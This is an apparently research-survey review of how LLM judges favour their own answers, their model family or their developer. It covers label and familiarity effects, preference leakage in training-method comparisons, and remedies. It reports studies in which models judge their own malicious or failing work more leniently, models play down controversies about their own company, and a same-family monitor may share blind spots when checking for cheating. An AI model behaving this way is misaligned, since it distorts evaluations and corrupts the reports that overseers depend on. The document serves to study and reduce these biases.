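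Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the idea on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They first measured how often eight judges agreed with the human votes. GPT-4 agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but 42.5% of the votes for other models' answers, a gap of 52 percentage points and the largest of any judge.

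Errors in the human votes could explain much of the gap. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better on 90 of 100 prompts, and people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. They would cast 18 votes against GPT-4, nine of them by mistake. A perfect judge would agree with half of those 18 votes, but with 81 of the 82 votes for GPT-4. By this measure, the perfect judge would have a self-preference of 49 points.

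In the perplexity experiment, four of the six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than the human voters did. Wataoka and colleagues then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. For four of the six models, answers with the same perplexity advantage won about equally often in both groups. If authorship had its own effect, the judge's own answers should have won more often.

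This experiment directly compares familiarity with authorship, and familiarity fits the results better for those four judges. But the models were small and are now old. The researchers left out GPT-4, which had the largest measured bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities. They later added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which also preferred predictable text more strongly than people did, but the data included no answers written by those models.

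The experiment also left the texts unchanged, so it shows only a correlation. An answer may be predictable to a judge because it follows the same rules that the judge learned in training. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the direct list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 favoured that answer because it followed GPT-4's own policies. If so, making the wording less predictable while keeping the disclaimer might not change the verdict.

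Newer data suggest that predictability doesn't explain all self-preference. Pombal and colleagues repeated their comparison on only the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. On programming problems, judges were still 1.48 times as likely to overlook failures in their own programs (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). On medical answers, the ratio was only 1.03, and on simple formatting instructions there was no self-preference. This control for predictability was coarse, because a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable within that quarter. For open-ended answers, familiarity could still explain nearly all of the small remaining effect.

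Familiarity could also make judges favour AI-written text in general, if models have learned to write alike. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines data from an earlier experiment on whether models favour model-written text, and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. The paper also cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which 20 judges compared pairs of equally good answers. Eight judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's.

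### Story ideas without a writing style

In an August 2026 study, Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. They gave ten recent models the same 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model chose 20 constraints for a story and repeated the task 30 times. All ten models rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how well the parts depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling. They rated each selection three times without knowing which model had chosen it.

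Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers therefore fitted the model

score = constant + s × own + judge + selector + selection.

"Own" is 1 when the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise, so s measures self-preference. The last three terms account for how generous the judge is, how good the selecting model usually is, and how good that particular selection is.

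With all ten judges included, s was 0.18 points. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it fell to 0.003, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.06. On every criterion, at least 81% of each of these two judges' ratings were one of two neighbouring scores, so they barely distinguished good selections from bad ones. They also scored their own selections about the same as everyone else's. The statistical model could still count this as self-preference if other judges gave those selections low scores. A random Yi judge in the four-family experiment would have looked biased for the same reason.

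A second analysis kept all ten judges and allowed each to have a different self-preference. The average was again 0.18, but the interval widened to −0.08 to 0.44, so chance could explain the apparent shared preference. The standard deviation between judges was 0.41, so even without a shared preference, some may have favoured their own selections by half a point or more while others marked theirs down.

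The paper treats this result as evidence against familiarity as the explanation. Each model had characteristic tastes, and a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The paper argues that if familiarity mattered, judges should have favoured the selections that matched their own tastes.

The perplexity hypothesis concerns wording, and every selection used sentences from the same list, in random order. This design removed most of the familiar wording and most of the clues to authorship, so familiar text and recognised authorship would both predict a null result. That result is better evidence against the idea that judges reliably reward the choices they would have made themselves.

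### Telling the judge who made the selection

The same researchers then tested the effect of labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored similarly in the blind test. They showed the judge every selection again, sometimes described as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The table gives the average scores.

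| Who made the selection | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, and all ten judges gave higher scores under that label. The true source made no detectable difference. The selections were the same under both labels, so neither quality nor familiar wording can explain the label's effect.

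Compared with blind scoring, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more under "other".

Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after having another model rewrite them in a uniform style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The label's effect therefore depended on the criterion, perhaps because the judges associate AI-written proposals, and their own in particular, with certain strengths and weaknesses.

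Panickssery and colleagues had seen early signs of a label effect. On one of their two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference when the researchers swapped the authorship labels on the summaries. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for these models on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either collection.

### AI reviewers and disclosed AI work

Labelling work as AI-made can also lower its score, even when the judge is an AI system. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference that requires authors to state how they used AI. Six AI reviewers rated versions of each paper that differed only in that statement, using a scale from 0 to 10.

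Compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI, statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors checking each step, lowered three reviewers' ratings. When asked for a rating without a written review, Gemini 4 Argon took off 0.48 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took off 0.19. Every reviewer gave lower ratings to papers described as written entirely by AI, with reductions of between 0.22 and 4.12 points.

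These results are compatible with those of the story experiment, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Chae and colleagues compared "you" with "another language model", so both labels named an AI system. Leysen and colleagues compared different amounts of AI work and never told a reviewer that the paper was its own. A judge could favour itself over other models and still trust people more than AI agents. A lower rating isn't necessarily irrational, because the disclosure gives the reviewer some information about reliability. Leysen and colleagues object that the reviewers applied the penalty without checking the code or data.

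Small penalties could still affect decisions. In a simulation where one AI reviewer accepted the top 27.4% of papers, Sonnet's 0.19-point penalty caused 18% more of the accepted papers to be rejected than a second review without the statement did.

Some versions of the agent statement named a product. If reviewers favoured their own developer, they should have penalised that developer's product least. The table shows the change in rating for the three language models that saw all the versions, when they were asked for a rating without a written review.

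| Reviewer | Agent not named | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.11 |

Haiku was mildest towards Claude, and Flash towards Gemini, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was also mildest towards Claude. This is weak evidence for family preference, because the researchers did not test the differences between named products, and most of those differences are about a tenth of a point or less.

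### The judge's own earlier message

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages, some from the user and some from itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model judges an action more leniently when it appears in one of the model's own messages. In their baseline, a user message contained the action and asked the model to rate it. In the other conditions, the action appeared in the model's own message, and the model rated it either in that message or in a later one. They tested ten models on software patches and on risky actions such as opening phishing links or leaking documents.

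The model often judged the same action more leniently when it appeared in the model's own message. In one test, this made it five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the software's files. The leniency was greater for bad work, so the ratings became less informative.

When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, a working patch scored higher than a failing one in 99% of random pairings. The figure fell to 92% when the patch was in an earlier message and to 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one response. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in similar formats, the figure stayed at 99%.

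Position alone therefore does not explain the effect. In the coding tests, the effect was strongest when the model had produced the work itself, and it often vanished when the researchers inserted another model's work into the judge's message. Khullar and colleagues infer that the model somehow recognises its own answer. Familiar wording could also produce the effect, as could a patch that matches the model's own understanding of the problem.

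It seems less likely that the judges deliberately recognise their own text, because St. Amand and colleagues found that models generally identified their own text less accurately when it appeared in their earlier messages than when a user supplied it. In the tests of phishing and similar threats, where the actions appeared in the conversation had some effect even though no judge had produced them.

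The effect isn't universal. Guey and Bougault found no sign that models defended drafts from earlier in the same conversation, perhaps because the corrections dealt with simple rules that left less room for leniency.

### Why a stated author mattered in one experiment and hardly in another

Khullar and colleagues also kept insecure patches in the user's message and changed only the stated author. They told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about authorship. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. Khullar and colleagues conclude that explicit statements of authorship don't reliably produce the bias, which seems to conflict with the result on story selections.

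The difference in size is smaller than these descriptions suggest. The label effect was 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 for story selections, about 7% of the range, and 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10 for research proposals, about 2%. Half a point on Khullar's scale is 5%, so the code experiment does not rule out a label effect as large as the one on proposals, though it makes one as large as the effect on stories unlikely for most models.

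The tasks also differed. A label may have more influence on judgments of a story idea's appeal, which is a matter of taste, than on judgments of a security flaw, which is in the code whoever wrote it. Both experiments are consistent with stated authorship having a small effect, larger on subjective tasks, and with a stronger effect when a model reviews work it has just produced.

### What the experiments can establish

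The effect of labels has the clearest experimental support, because researchers changed a few words and left the judged work alone. The effect of conversation position has similar support, though in coding it mainly matters for the model's own work. Neither explains much of the self-preference in ordinary blind comparisons, where the prompt names no author and presents all the answers in the same way. Both matter more when an AI agent checks its own work, or when an answer mentions which model wrote it.

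The evidence is weaker for the causes that could operate in a blind comparison, self-recognition and familiarity. Fine-tuning experiments show that training a judge to identify certain text as its own can make it prefer that text, but the evidence from ordinary judges is correlational and may reflect how they rate the text's quality. The evidence for familiarity is all correlational, although familiarity accounts for much of the measured bias in several open models.

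An experiment could separate familiarity from recognised authorship by making another model's text more predictable to a judge without teaching the judge anything about who wrote it. For example, researchers could fine-tune the judge on that model's answers, then measure how strongly it prefers new answers from the model and how often it claims them as its own. If preference rose but claiming did not, familiarity would be the better explanation. The researchers would also have to check that fine-tuning had not changed the judge's knowledge or standards, since a judge that had learned the other model's mistakes would overlook them because it shared them, not because the text was familiar.

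## When a judge's bias changes which training method wins

A judge's preference for certain answers changes which training method wins only if it helps the worse method more than the better one, by a margin larger than the true difference between them.

The formula for a judge's bonus to its own answers extends to two methods. Let δ now be method A's true lead over method B, in log-odds, and let b(A) and b(B) be the judge's bonuses for answers from the models trained with A and B. The judge then prefers A's answer with probability

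σ(δ + b(A) − b(B)), where σ is the same function as before, which turns log-odds into a probability.

Only the difference between the two bonuses matters. The table uses invented bonuses and a δ of 0.2, so a fair judge would prefer A's answers 55% of the time.

| Judge's connection to the training | Bonus for A | Bonus for B | A's measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods start from a base model in the judge's family | 0.4 | 0.4 | 55% |
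| A uses human-written answers, B uses answers the judge wrote | 0 | 0.4 | 45% |
| A uses the judge's choices between answers, B uses answers the judge wrote | 0.1 | 0.4 | 47.5% |

Awuni and colleagues measured a family preference of 6.7 points, which would usually belong in the first row. This preference could still change the ranking of the methods, because a method that changes the model's writing more may also remove more of what the judge favors.

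### How Li and colleagues measured leakage

Li and colleagues had three teacher models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers, which gave three students per base model. They started from versions without post-training because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's answers. The three teachers then judged every pair of students on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

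A training method includes its data, so each of these pairs compares two methods that differ only in which model wrote the answers. The choice of judge can change which method wins. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred the Mistral student trained on its own answers over the one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in 36.8%. A developer who relied on either judge would therefore choose that judge's own data.

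To score the leakage, let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives the student of teacher i, and let M(i) be the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. The preference leakage score is

½ · [ (W(i, i) − M(i)) / M(i) + (W(j, j) − M(j)) / M(j) ].

In the Mistral example, the average win rates are 45.95% for GPT-4o's student and 54.05% for Gemini's. Each judge rates its own student 9.15 points above that student's average. This is 19.9% of 45.95 and 16.9% of 54.05, and the score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. If the students are fairly evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is almost the same as the change in win rate, in percentage points, when the judge changes (18.3 here).

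The score combines both judges' biases without separating them. In log-odds, GPT-4o rated its own student 0.20 ahead of Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT-4o's student 0.54 behind. If each judge gave its own student the same bonus, that bonus was 0.37 and Gemini's student was better, with a win rate of 54% without the bias. But if Gemini's bonus was more than about 2.6 times GPT-4o's, GPT-4o's student was better. Three annotators compared the students on 100 AlpacaEval questions. By their verdicts, Gemini favored its own students most, GPT-4o less, and Llama least, but 100 questions are too few to tell which student was better.

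### How large the effect is

The table shows scores averaged over the two benchmarks. It includes pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers later added as a fourth teacher and judge.

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
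| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Li and colleagues call the problem widespread, and eight of the twelve scores are above 10%. But six of those eight involve Gemini, and pairs with Llama show leakage only when the other judge is Gemini. A score near zero could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that the two teachers write so similarly that each judge favoured both students about equally.

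Repeated runs gave similar results. Rewording the judge's instructions had a larger effect, raising the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, but it did not remove the leakage. With Chinese training data and questions, the average for that pair of judges was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English. All of the judges date from 2024, so the figures may differ for current ones.

### What makes leakage worse

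Li and colleagues ran most of their follow-up experiments on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. They first varied how closely the judge was related to the model that generated the training data.

| Who judged, relative to who wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher of the model that wrote the data, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The teacher of the model that wrote the data, new prompts | 22.3% |
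| A close relative (GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative (GPT-3.5 Turbo or Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |

The second and third rows describe indirect leakage. A Mistral model learned from GPT-4o's answers and then wrote the training data for a new Mistral model, which GPT-4o judged. The leakage was almost as large as it was without the extra step. A laboratory may therefore have the problem without using the judge's text, if it trains on data from an open model that learned from the judge. When a different model from GPT-4o's company was the judge, the score fell by more than half.

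The researchers also mixed the teacher's answers with human-written ones or with answers from other models. Leakage rose with the teacher's share of the data, from 10% upwards, with no threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage was slightly higher in smaller students, with Llama 3 students scoring 26.8% at one billion parameters and 23.4% at eight billion. Automated searches for training methods mostly use small models.

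The most important experiment for ranking training methods varied the method itself. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the 23.6% score above. In another version, the students first learned from human-written answers, and the teacher then only chose the better of two answers for DPO training. The score fell to 5.2%. When the researchers did no training and put four of the teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, the score was −2.7%.

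Two methods can therefore use the same teacher but benefit unequally when that teacher is the judge. If, within each method, every judge gives its own student the same bonus, scores of 23.6% for fine-tuning and 5.2% for DPO correspond to bonuses of roughly 0.47 and 0.10 in log-odds. The difference of 0.37 would turn a true 59% win rate for the DPO model into a tie. This is an extrapolation, because Li and colleagues only compared students trained by the same method.

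Leakage also varied by type of question. It was lowest on mathematics and higher on writing and programming, where several answers can be acceptable. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, apparently by mistake.) Leakage therefore tends to be worst on open-ended questions, where researchers have the fewest alternatives to a judge.

### Why leakage is hard to notice

Li and colleagues consider leakage harder to detect than a judge's preference for its own answers. When they showed each judge one answer and asked whether a student of its own had written it, accuracy was between 41% and 53%. With two answers to choose from, it was between 30% and 52%. But after training on labelled examples, BERT, a much smaller language model, could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. The students' answers therefore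 contain traces of their teachers that the judges could not reliably identify when asked.

The researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their original style, formatting or wording, and used Gemini 2.0 because Gemini 1.5 had been withdrawn. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the formatting and 11.2% without the wording. For Llama and Gemini it fell less, from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2% respectively. Surface features therefore explain part of the leakage. Some of the rest may come from content, such as the points the teacher model tends to include in an answer. These results fit better with judges rewarding familiar text than with judges recognising authorship.

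Most developers don't disclose what they trained on, so public leaderboards give outsiders little evidence about this bias. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on the outputs of GPT models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, which uses human votes. It ranked GPT-4 itself one place higher. These shifts are small among the 41 models on both leaderboards, and the leaderboards also use different questions.

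### One model family in several roles

Automated research gives a judge's model family more ways to influence the result, because models from that family can also choose the methods. In Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated researchers, for example, Chen and colleagues assigned the roles as follows.

| Role | Model |
|---|---|
| Surveying earlier research | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Proposing and running training methods | Claude Opus 4.8 |
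| Approving the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Staging and judging the Petri audits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Rating the novelty of human and AI ideas | Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 |
| Confirming suspected cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |

The appendices on the Petri audits mention no judge from another company. Adding one would have been practical because Anthropic had already used judges from three developers in Petri 2.0, and a second judge can score saved transcripts without repeating the conversations.

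The judge is related to the models whose work it assesses, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence of bias. Demonstrating bias would require showing that an equally capable, unrelated judge gives different results, and the study has no such comparison.

Several features of the study make a large bias less likely. The ban on copying from stronger models blocks the usual route for preference leakage, although a little Claude-written text could still get through. For instance, the winning method for deception put a fixed phrase of three to five words in front of some of the target model's own answers. In the ten main searches, the Petri judge was comparing trained and untrained versions of small models from other companies, so a simple preference for Claude models would not have affected the comparison.

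The novelty ratings are also mildly reassuring. On a scale of 1 to 100, the three Claude judges gave human ideas an average of 45 for distance from earlier work and 42 for surprise, compared with 37 and 33 for typical ideas from the automated researchers. A judge with a strong preference for Claude's ideas would probably not have rated the human ideas higher, although the human ideas may have deserved an even larger lead.

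Bias is harder to rule out where the search selected for higher Petri scores, as it did with GLM-4-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. If a judge gives higher scores to a certain manner of refusing or apologising, dozens of rounds of selection can push the target model towards it without any of the judge's text entering the training data. In the Opus 4.8 run, the target, every candidate and the released model used for comparison all belonged to the judge's family. A family bonus should therefore mostly cancel in that ranking, as in the first row of the calculation above, but a bonus for a particular manner would not.

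Approving code and checking for cheating may be a bigger problem than judging. A monitor running on the same model as the researcher has the same gaps in its knowledge, so it is likely to miss some of the same flaws. The study's count of cheating would leave out any violation that both overlook. This would be shared error rather than favouritism, but it could have the same effect on the ranking.

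### AI reviewers and AI-written research plans

Someone has to choose which new training methods to try before any model is trained with them, and a physics study suggests that AI reviewers would choose differently from people. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, July 2026) used eight research projects conceived by experts. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc working on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and so did ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek models from mid-2025. ChatGPT corrected the grammar of the human plans to make authorship less obvious.

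Four senior physicists and two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, then rated all 32 plans without being told who had written them. They rated each plan from 1 to 5 on clarity, choice of methods, planning of resources, and feasibility. The table gives the average ratings.

| Author of the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
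| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human researcher | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The human reviewers rated human and AI plans almost equally, while the AI reviewers rated the AI plans about 0.9 points higher. The order changed too, with ChatGPT's plans ranked last by the human reviewers and first by both AI reviewers. The human reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, while the AI reviewers preferred the AI plans in all eight. The result was the same when the AI rated the plans before guessing who wrote them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, had a gap of only half a point.

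Liu and colleagues found no sign that AI reviewers preferred plans from their own company, noting that both reviewers ranked ChatGPT's plans first. A better test is to compare the two reviewers' scores for the same plans. Claude rated Claude's plans 0.09 points higher than ChatGPT did, and ChatGPT rated ChatGPT's plans 0.03 points higher than Claude did. With only eight plans per author, differences this small are very weak evidence of self-preference.

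It is less clear that the AI reviewers were wrong. They favored AI plans by 1.1 to 1.2 points on clarity and resources, but only 0.6 to 0.8 on methods and feasibility. The rubric reserved top marks for plans that specified datasets, software and computing needs precisely, and AI models tend to list these exhaustively. The AI reviewers may have applied the rubric more literally than the physicists, who often disagreed with one another. Either way, a laboratory that lets an AI model choose between human and AI proposals for training methods could test mostly the AI ones.

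Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also correctly identified whether a human or an AI wrote each plan, so hiding the authors' names would not have kept this from them. The human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, although the paper's abstract mistakenly gives their accuracy as 100%.

### Models that discuss the company behind them

A model could also favour the company or training approach that produced it, even if it preferred no particular writing style. The closest evidence concerns companies. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether AI models play down their developers' controversies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 models, three from each company, respond to them. The 25 prompt templates included requests for a summary and questions about whether the author was fair or whether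 to boycott the company. Judges from the same seven companies scored each response from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company in the story.

Some models are kinder to everyone, and some stories are worse than others. Finke and Casper therefore fitted the model

score = average + model + story + judge + template + θ · x,

where x is ½ if the story is about the model's own company and −½ if it isn't. This makes θ the extra favour that a model shows its own company after allowing for everything else. A value of 1 would mean that the model was as kind as possible to its own company and as harsh as possible to all the others.

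| Company | θ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from four of the seven companies favoured their own developer, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. By the definition above, the effect is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. A user would not notice a shift of 0.14 points in a single conversation. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before running the test, which limited their ability to choose an analysis that suited the result.

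A model could be lenient by doubting the story. Anthropic models showed signs of suspecting that an article was fabricated in 22% of their responses to stories about Anthropic and 9% of their responses to stories about other companies, according to a keyword search. Claude models were also the only ones that sometimes told the user about their conflict of interest.

Finke and Casper cannot say where the favouritism comes from. A company might have trained for it deliberately, or it might be a side effect of training on the company's own documents. A model might also have developed its own goal of protecting its developer. At each of the four companies, the newest model showed the least favouritism or tied for the least, but the differences were often small, and newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested.

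The researchers found no favouritism when the models acted as judges. The estimates for all seven companies were between −0.005 and 0.016, and none differed significantly from zero. This is good evidence that the judges did not distort the main result, but weak evidence that AI judges are impartial in general. The test measured whether judges scored responses differently when the story was about their own company, not whether they favoured responses written by that company's models. The judges also rated how favourable a response was, not whether the company deserved the criticism, so it isn't obvious whether a judge that favoured its own company would have given higher or lower scores.

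### A crossed experiment on training methods

None of these studies tested whether a model favours the training approach that produced it. A bias toward a company may not extend to its methods, because several companies use the same methods and a model may have little information about how its developer trained it. The question matters more as AI agents start to choose between methods, and researchers could test it by having every judge assess every method.

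Li and colleagues tested combinations of teachers and judges, but they never directly compared different training procedures, and they used only a small human check of which student was better. A fuller version could start from a base model whose developer made none of the judges. Researchers would train it by supervised fine-tuning on answers from each of three companies' models and from people, and by DPO on choices from the same four sources. A ninth method, reinforcement learning with rewards from a program that checks the answers, would use no teacher. With five random seeds for each method, there would be 45 training runs. The three teacher models and human raters would then judge every pair of methods, and the trained models would also take a test with known answers.

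If q(m) is the quality of method m according to the human raters or the known answers, the log-odds that judge j prefers method m to method n are

q(m) − q(n) + b(j, m) − b(j, n).

The bonuses b show whether a judge favours methods that used its own text, its own choices or neither. Researchers could then see whether adding a judge's bonuses to the true qualities changes which method comes first. All the judges would read the same answers, so a lucky training run would affect all their scores about equally, and the comparison between judges should be more precise than the comparison between methods.

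This part of the experiment would measure leakage but not loyalty to a method, because a judge that sees only answers doesn't know which method it is favouring. To test for loyalty, researchers could give each judge a short written account of every method and its results, and ask which method a developer should adopt. Only the label on each account would change. Some copies would say that the judge's own developer had used the method to train the judge, some would name another company, and some would name nobody. If a judge recommended a method more often when the label named its own developer, neither the quality of the method nor the style of the account could explain the difference.

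The experiment could also cover the choice of which training methods to try. AI agents from each company and human researchers would write proposals, and reviewers from every group would rank them all. The researchers would then train a model on every proposal, including those nobody picked. Testing 90 proposals with three seeds each would take 135 GPU-hours at the half hour of GPU time per method that Anthropic's August study allowed. The results would show whether the proposals that AI reviewers prefer produce better models. Liu and colleagues could not answer this question because they rated plans rather than finished projects.

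## How to reduce the bias, and how well each remedy works

A laboratory that suspects its judge is biased can change the answers the judge reads, the questions it is asked, the scores it gives, or the judge itself. Researchers have tried all four, mostly on finished models answering questions. None of the experiments below compared two training methods, so their results are only a guide to how well a remedy would work in such a comparison.

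### Hiding who wrote an answer

If a judge favours text it recognises as its own, disguising the text should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, by Taslim Mahbub and Shi Feng, tests a very light disguise. Models read passages of about 4,200 words, chose one of four answers to a question and gave a short reason. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's. Mahbub and Feng concentrated on pairs where only the other model's answer was right, so a judge that chose its own answer was always mistaken. They then had an outside model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

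| Judge | Correct verdicts before (%) | Correct verdicts after (%) | Recognised own answers before (%) | Recognised own answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

Changing two words made these judges three to seven points more accurate. Human raters compared 500 answers before and after the change and saw no difference in quality, so clumsy wording is unlikely to explain the gain. Mahbub and Feng credit weaker self-recognition, but recognition fell by only one to three points, and Mistral gained the most although it had rarely recognised its own answers before the change. The change may have worked partly by making the text less predictable to the judge.

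Three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The synonyms can also lower accuracy, because a judge that chooses its own answers less often may also reject some that are correct. When Mahbub and Feng included pairs where the judge's own answer was correct, accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had shown some of the strongest self-preference.

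A more thorough disguise increased self-preference. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its opponent's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. If style were the only cause, self-preference should have disappeared. The researchers suggest that once the style was the same, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was its own incorrect one. Disguise therefore does nothing about shared mistakes. It is similarly limited against preference leakage. When Li and colleagues rewrote the students' answers, the effect fell by only about half for one pair of judges.

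### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Instead of changing the answers, a laboratory can measure how much a judge overrates them. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected independent quality ratings for this purpose. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The researchers then fitted a model that, in simplified form, is

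judge's score = a + h × human score + s × own + f × family.

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if a related model did. The terms a and h allow for a judge that is stricter than people or less sensitive to quality, so the formula doesn't count leniency as favouritism. The terms s and f are the bonuses a judge gives to its own answers and to those of related models. Suppose a is 0, h is 0.8 and s is 0.25, and people score two answers at 0.5 each. The judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. Subtracting s from the first score makes the two equal.

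GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The bias was small, but good models also scored close together. Most averages were above 0.9, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the size of the bias.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting the estimated bonuses from new scores. Their main analysis tests the estimates, but not whether the corrected scores produce a better ranking. The correction also depends on the accuracy of the human ratings. If these are noisy, they understate real differences in quality, and the correction may count deserved credit as bias. It also assumes that judges and people share all other tastes. If a judge likes long answers more than people do but writes short ones itself,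 the two effects can cancel, making its self-preference appear to be zero. In this dataset, though, controlling for length made little difference.

The formula can't correct a comparison of training methods without another term. To account for preference leakage, the laboratory would have to estimate a separate bonus for each method from human ratings of that method's answers. Those ratings would already provide a human comparison of the two methods, so the judge would mainly be useful for extending that comparison to more prompts.

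### Pairs of equal quality and narrower questions

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers use other models to establish how good the answers are. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 2,000 answers from 20 other models. This cost $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human raters. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale.

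A fair judge should not prefer its own answer in such a pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time. When it compared two equally good answers by other models, it chose a designated one 43.4% of the time. The measured bias is the difference, 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points by the same measure.

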